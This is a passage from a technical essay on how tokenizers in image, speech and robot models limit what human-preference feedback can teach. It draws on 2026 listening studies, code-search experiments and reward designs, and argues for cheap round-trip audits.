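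Gao, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search*, ran searches of this kind with several scorers, including PickScore and HPSv2, which predict people's choices between images. Their main tokenizer, FlexTok, puts the broad content of an image in its first tokens and the details in later ones, so the search can decode a few tokens, keep the most promising beginnings and extend them. It produced recognisable images from a text prompt even without a trained generator. With an ordinary grid, the first tokens describe only the top-left corner, and searching every combination of tokens would take too much computation. A developer with a grid tokenizer can sample many images from the policy and keep the best, but this finds only outputs that the policy already produces fairly often.

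The search may also exploit flaws in its scorer. When Lao Beyer and colleagues adjusted pixels directly to raise the CLIP score, the score from a second model, SigLIP, barely moved, from −16.2 to −14.4. Adjusting the codes of the same starting images raised the SigLIP score to −0.3, which suggests the images really improved. Starting from images that already resembled the prompt raised it further, to 2.6, so a search that fails from one starting point may succeed from another.

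Because a search can miss the best code, it gives only bounds. Suppose raters give the ideal outputs an average of 8.5 out of 10, the encoder's reconstructions 7, the best outputs found by search 8, and the trained model's outputs 6. These figures are also invented. If the ideal outputs really are the best possible, then

representation limit ≤ 8.5 − 8 = 0.5

learning limit ≥ 8 − 6 = 2

Without the search, the developer would have blamed the tokenizer for 1.5 points and learning for only 1. A successful search shows that the codes can express what people want, but a failed search doesn't show that they can't.

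### Listening tests that come close

*CodecMOS-Accent* (Huang, Sanders and Cooper, 2026), a study of speech, comes closest to the full comparison. In it, 25 listeners rated original recordings, versions of those recordings encoded and decoded by one of nine tokenizers, and speech from 15 voice-cloning systems. They gave 19,600 sets of ratings, covering naturalness and whether the speaker and accent matched a reference recording. The table shows some of the averages on a five-point scale. NeuTTS Air is a voice-cloning system that generates NeuCodec's codes.

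| Speech | Naturalness | Same speaker | Same accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 4.05 | 4.76 | 4.68 |
| FACodec, round trip | 4.07 | 4.67 | 4.61 |
| NeuCodec, round trip | 4.05 | 4.12 | 4.21 |
| Mimi, round trip | 3.26 | 4.30 | 4.28 |
| NeuTTS Air | 4.06 | 3.27 | 3.56 |

NeuCodec's reconstructions sounded as natural as the originals but less like the same person. Encoding and decoding lowered speaker similarity by 0.64 points, and NeuTTS Air lowered it by another 0.85. On this test, both the tokenizer and the trained model contributed to the loss of identity. The second figure probably overstates the loss due to learning, because NeuTTS Air had to infer the voice from a different recording, while the tokenizer received the recording it had to reproduce.

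The choice of originals matters. Listeners rated CosyVoice 2, another cloning system, at 4.43 for naturalness, well above the real recordings, which contain acoustic flaws. A developer who treated those recordings as the ideal would see no room to improve naturalness. Listeners rated samples one at a time instead of choosing between pairs, so the study doesn't show how often a round trip would change a preference.

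*Kanade* (2026) reports a similar comparison for overall sound quality on a scale of 0 to 100. Listeners gave a median score of 78 to the originals, 77 to reconstructions by the tokenizer X-Codec 2, and 72 to a speech model using its tokens. Here the tokenizer seems to have reduced quality very little. However, the model's ratings came from a separate test, and the margins of error for the two lower scores overlap.

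Automatic classifiers can run a cheaper version of the test. Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, put speech through 17 tokenizers and checked whether classifiers still assigned the same labels for traits such as accent and emotion. Each tokenizer had several codebooks, with later ones adding detail. On average, agreement on laughter reached nine-tenths of its final level with about 20 per cent of the codebooks, while sneezes and coughs needed 50 to 60 per cent. Disgust, surprise and fear needed more codebooks than common emotions such as anger, and Irish and South African accents needed more than better-represented ones. Using fewer codebooks to save computing could therefore harm some speakers more than others. But agreement can reach nine-tenths of a low final level while the trait is still badly preserved, and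 Lee and colleagues say human judgements are also needed.

Classifiers and people may also rely on different cues. Li, Nayak and Coler (2026), in *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?*, varied the speed, pitch and loudness of synthetic speech. Human listeners judged sarcasm mainly by loudness, whereas an AI model that takes audio as input gave more weight to speed. If a tokenizer kept speed but lost loudness, such a model might still classify the speech as sarcastic when people could no longer hear the sarcasm. This is a realistic risk because tokens hardly changed with overall volume in most of the speech networks that Onda and colleagues tested.

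### What developers fix before feedback arrives

Systems released in 2026 commonly train the tokenizer first and use feedback only afterwards. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARM*, describe a model that generates and edits images using 65,536 possible codes per token. The loss for its tokenizer was

loss = caption + 5 · pixels + 5 · text match + features

The four terms measure how well a language model can predict the image's caption from the codes, how well a decoder can rebuild the pixels, and how closely the codes match the accompanying text and the features of an existing vision network. GRPO then changed only how the policy chooses image codes, with OpenAI models scoring the decoded images. This raised an image-editing score from 5.75 to 6.68, so the codes could already express better edits than the policy had been making. But if people later ask for something the four terms failed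 to preserve, such as legible small print, this kind of training can't add it to the codes.

The tokenizer's training objective therefore determines in advance which preferences people can teach. In robots, this may have physical consequences. *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes an action tokenizer trained on one million action sequences and then used to train a robot model. If the tokenizer gave a gentle grip and a firm one the same codes, a policy that acted through those codes couldn't learn from feedback to grip more gently. A review, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), reports that dividing movements into fixed bins already degrades fine two-handed control, and that a learned tokenizer reduces the problem.

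Freezing the codes has practical advantages. According to the *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026), the developers of this speech and music generator improved its decoder after fixing the encoder and quantizer, so models already trained on the codes would still work with it. The generator then learned through GRPO from rewards based on finished audio. One model writes a caption of the audio, another scores from 0 to 100 how well the caption fits the request, and for speech the reward is

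reward = (score/100) · e^(−3E)

where E is the share of words or characters that a speech recogniser gets wrong. If E exceeds one half, the reward is zero. Since the style judgement passes through a caption, a sincere and a sarcastic reading earn the same reward if the caption doesn't mention the difference, even when the codes preserve it.

Rewards computed on codes, like those Xiang and colleagues used in one stage of training, have a different gap because they don't measure anything the decoder adds. In *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), for example, the language model chooses among 6,561 speech codes, and the decoder combines them with a separate description of the speaker's voice. A code-based reward would give the same score whichever voice the decoder used, even if it imitated someone who hadn't consented. A safety filter that read only the codes wouldn't detect the imitation either. Developers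 therefore need to check at least some finished outputs, even if they use codes for most of the training.

This system also receives continuous audio, which preserves more of a user's tone than the codes do, so it might recognise a subtle tone that it can't reproduce. A test of its listening ability would then be weak evidence of which ways of speaking people could teach it.

### Losses that averages hide

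A loss that matters for safety may barely affect an average. Suppose 1 per cent of image pairs differ only in the dose printed on a medicine packet, and the round trip makes every such dose unreadable. If nothing else changes, agreement with the panel falls from 90 per cent to

0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × 50 = 89.6 per cent

A test with 500 pairs would contain about five of these and couldn't detect such a small drop. The developer has to test medicine packets separately.

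Even near-perfect accuracy can leave important errors. *Next-Concept Modeling* (2026) uses a learned tokenizer that compresses text, so it can make mistakes that an ordinary text tokenizer can't. On a dataset of news articles and summaries, it recovered 99.79 per cent of tokens, or about one error in every 500. The errors often replaced a word or name with a related one. Swapping one drug's name for another's could be dangerous, but the accuracy score would count it the same as a harmless synonym. On Sudoku puzzles, where one wrong digit can ruin a solution, the tokenizer recovered 100 per cent of tokens.

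Speech has a similar problem. In Huang and colleagues' study, an automatic quality score called UTMOS had a correlation of 0.96 with human ratings of naturalness across systems, but only 0.55 with speaker similarity. It gave NeuCodec's reconstructions 3.95 and the originals 4.08, a small difference that doesn't reflect how much of the speakers' identity the reconstructions lost.

Some developers already split their tests by content. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) evaluates image tokenizers in six domains, including about 70,000 images of faces, 24,300 of documents and 3,600 of computer screens. A single average over all the images would give faces about 19 times as much weight as screens. TokBench likewise scores text and faces separately.

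The test also needs many examples to detect rare but serious errors. If a developer checks 3,000 medicine packets and finds no altered dose, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below one in 1,000. Software that reads text can do most of this checking, but human listeners have to judge sarcasm because no automatic measure has a comparable record of detecting it.

### When an audit is worth its price

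Developers have good reasons not to preserve every detail. StepAudio 3 Gen uses 16 codebooks 12.5 times a second, so putting all its codes in one sequence would take 12,000 tokens per minute of sound. Its developers call such sequences prohibitively long. They have the main model choose only the first code at each step, which takes 750 tokens per minute, and a smaller network fills in the other fifteen.

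Finer codes can also interfere with what a model already knows. In StepAudio, the fifteen extra codes produce a much stronger training signal than the main model's own predictions. The developers feared this signal would damage the model's ability with text, so they blocked it from reaching the main model until late in training. The *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler solution, which is to use a tokenizer with a single codebook so that generating speech works like ordinary text generation.

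These drawbacks are reasons against making every code finer, but not against testing, because a small audit takes few resources compared with training a large model. Judging 500 pairs once before and once after a round trip takes 1,000 judgements, about a twentieth of the number in Huang and colleagues' study. Lao Beyer and colleagues' search took seven seconds per image on one graphics processor, so 500 images would take about an hour. Their tokenizer used only 32 tokens, so a search over a large grid would take longer.

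An audit is worth its price if

p · L > cost

where p is the chance that it reveals a problem the developer would then fix, and L is the loss this would avoid. If an audit costs $5,000 and retraining the policy later would cost $500,000, it pays for itself when p is above 1 per cent. The case is strongest before the policy's main training, when the developer can still change the tokenizer without discarding that work. It is also strong when further feedback has stopped improving a model, because the audit can show whether to collect more or turn to the more expensive remedies, such as a new encoder.

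If a voice assistant sounds flat, the developer can start by encoding and decoding a few lively recordings. If the results still sound lively, the codes can express what listeners want, and the developer can move on to improving the feedback. If the results sound flat, the developer should search for codes that decode to livelier speech before deciding to replace the tokenizer. A text model with a lossless tokenizer doesn't need this test.
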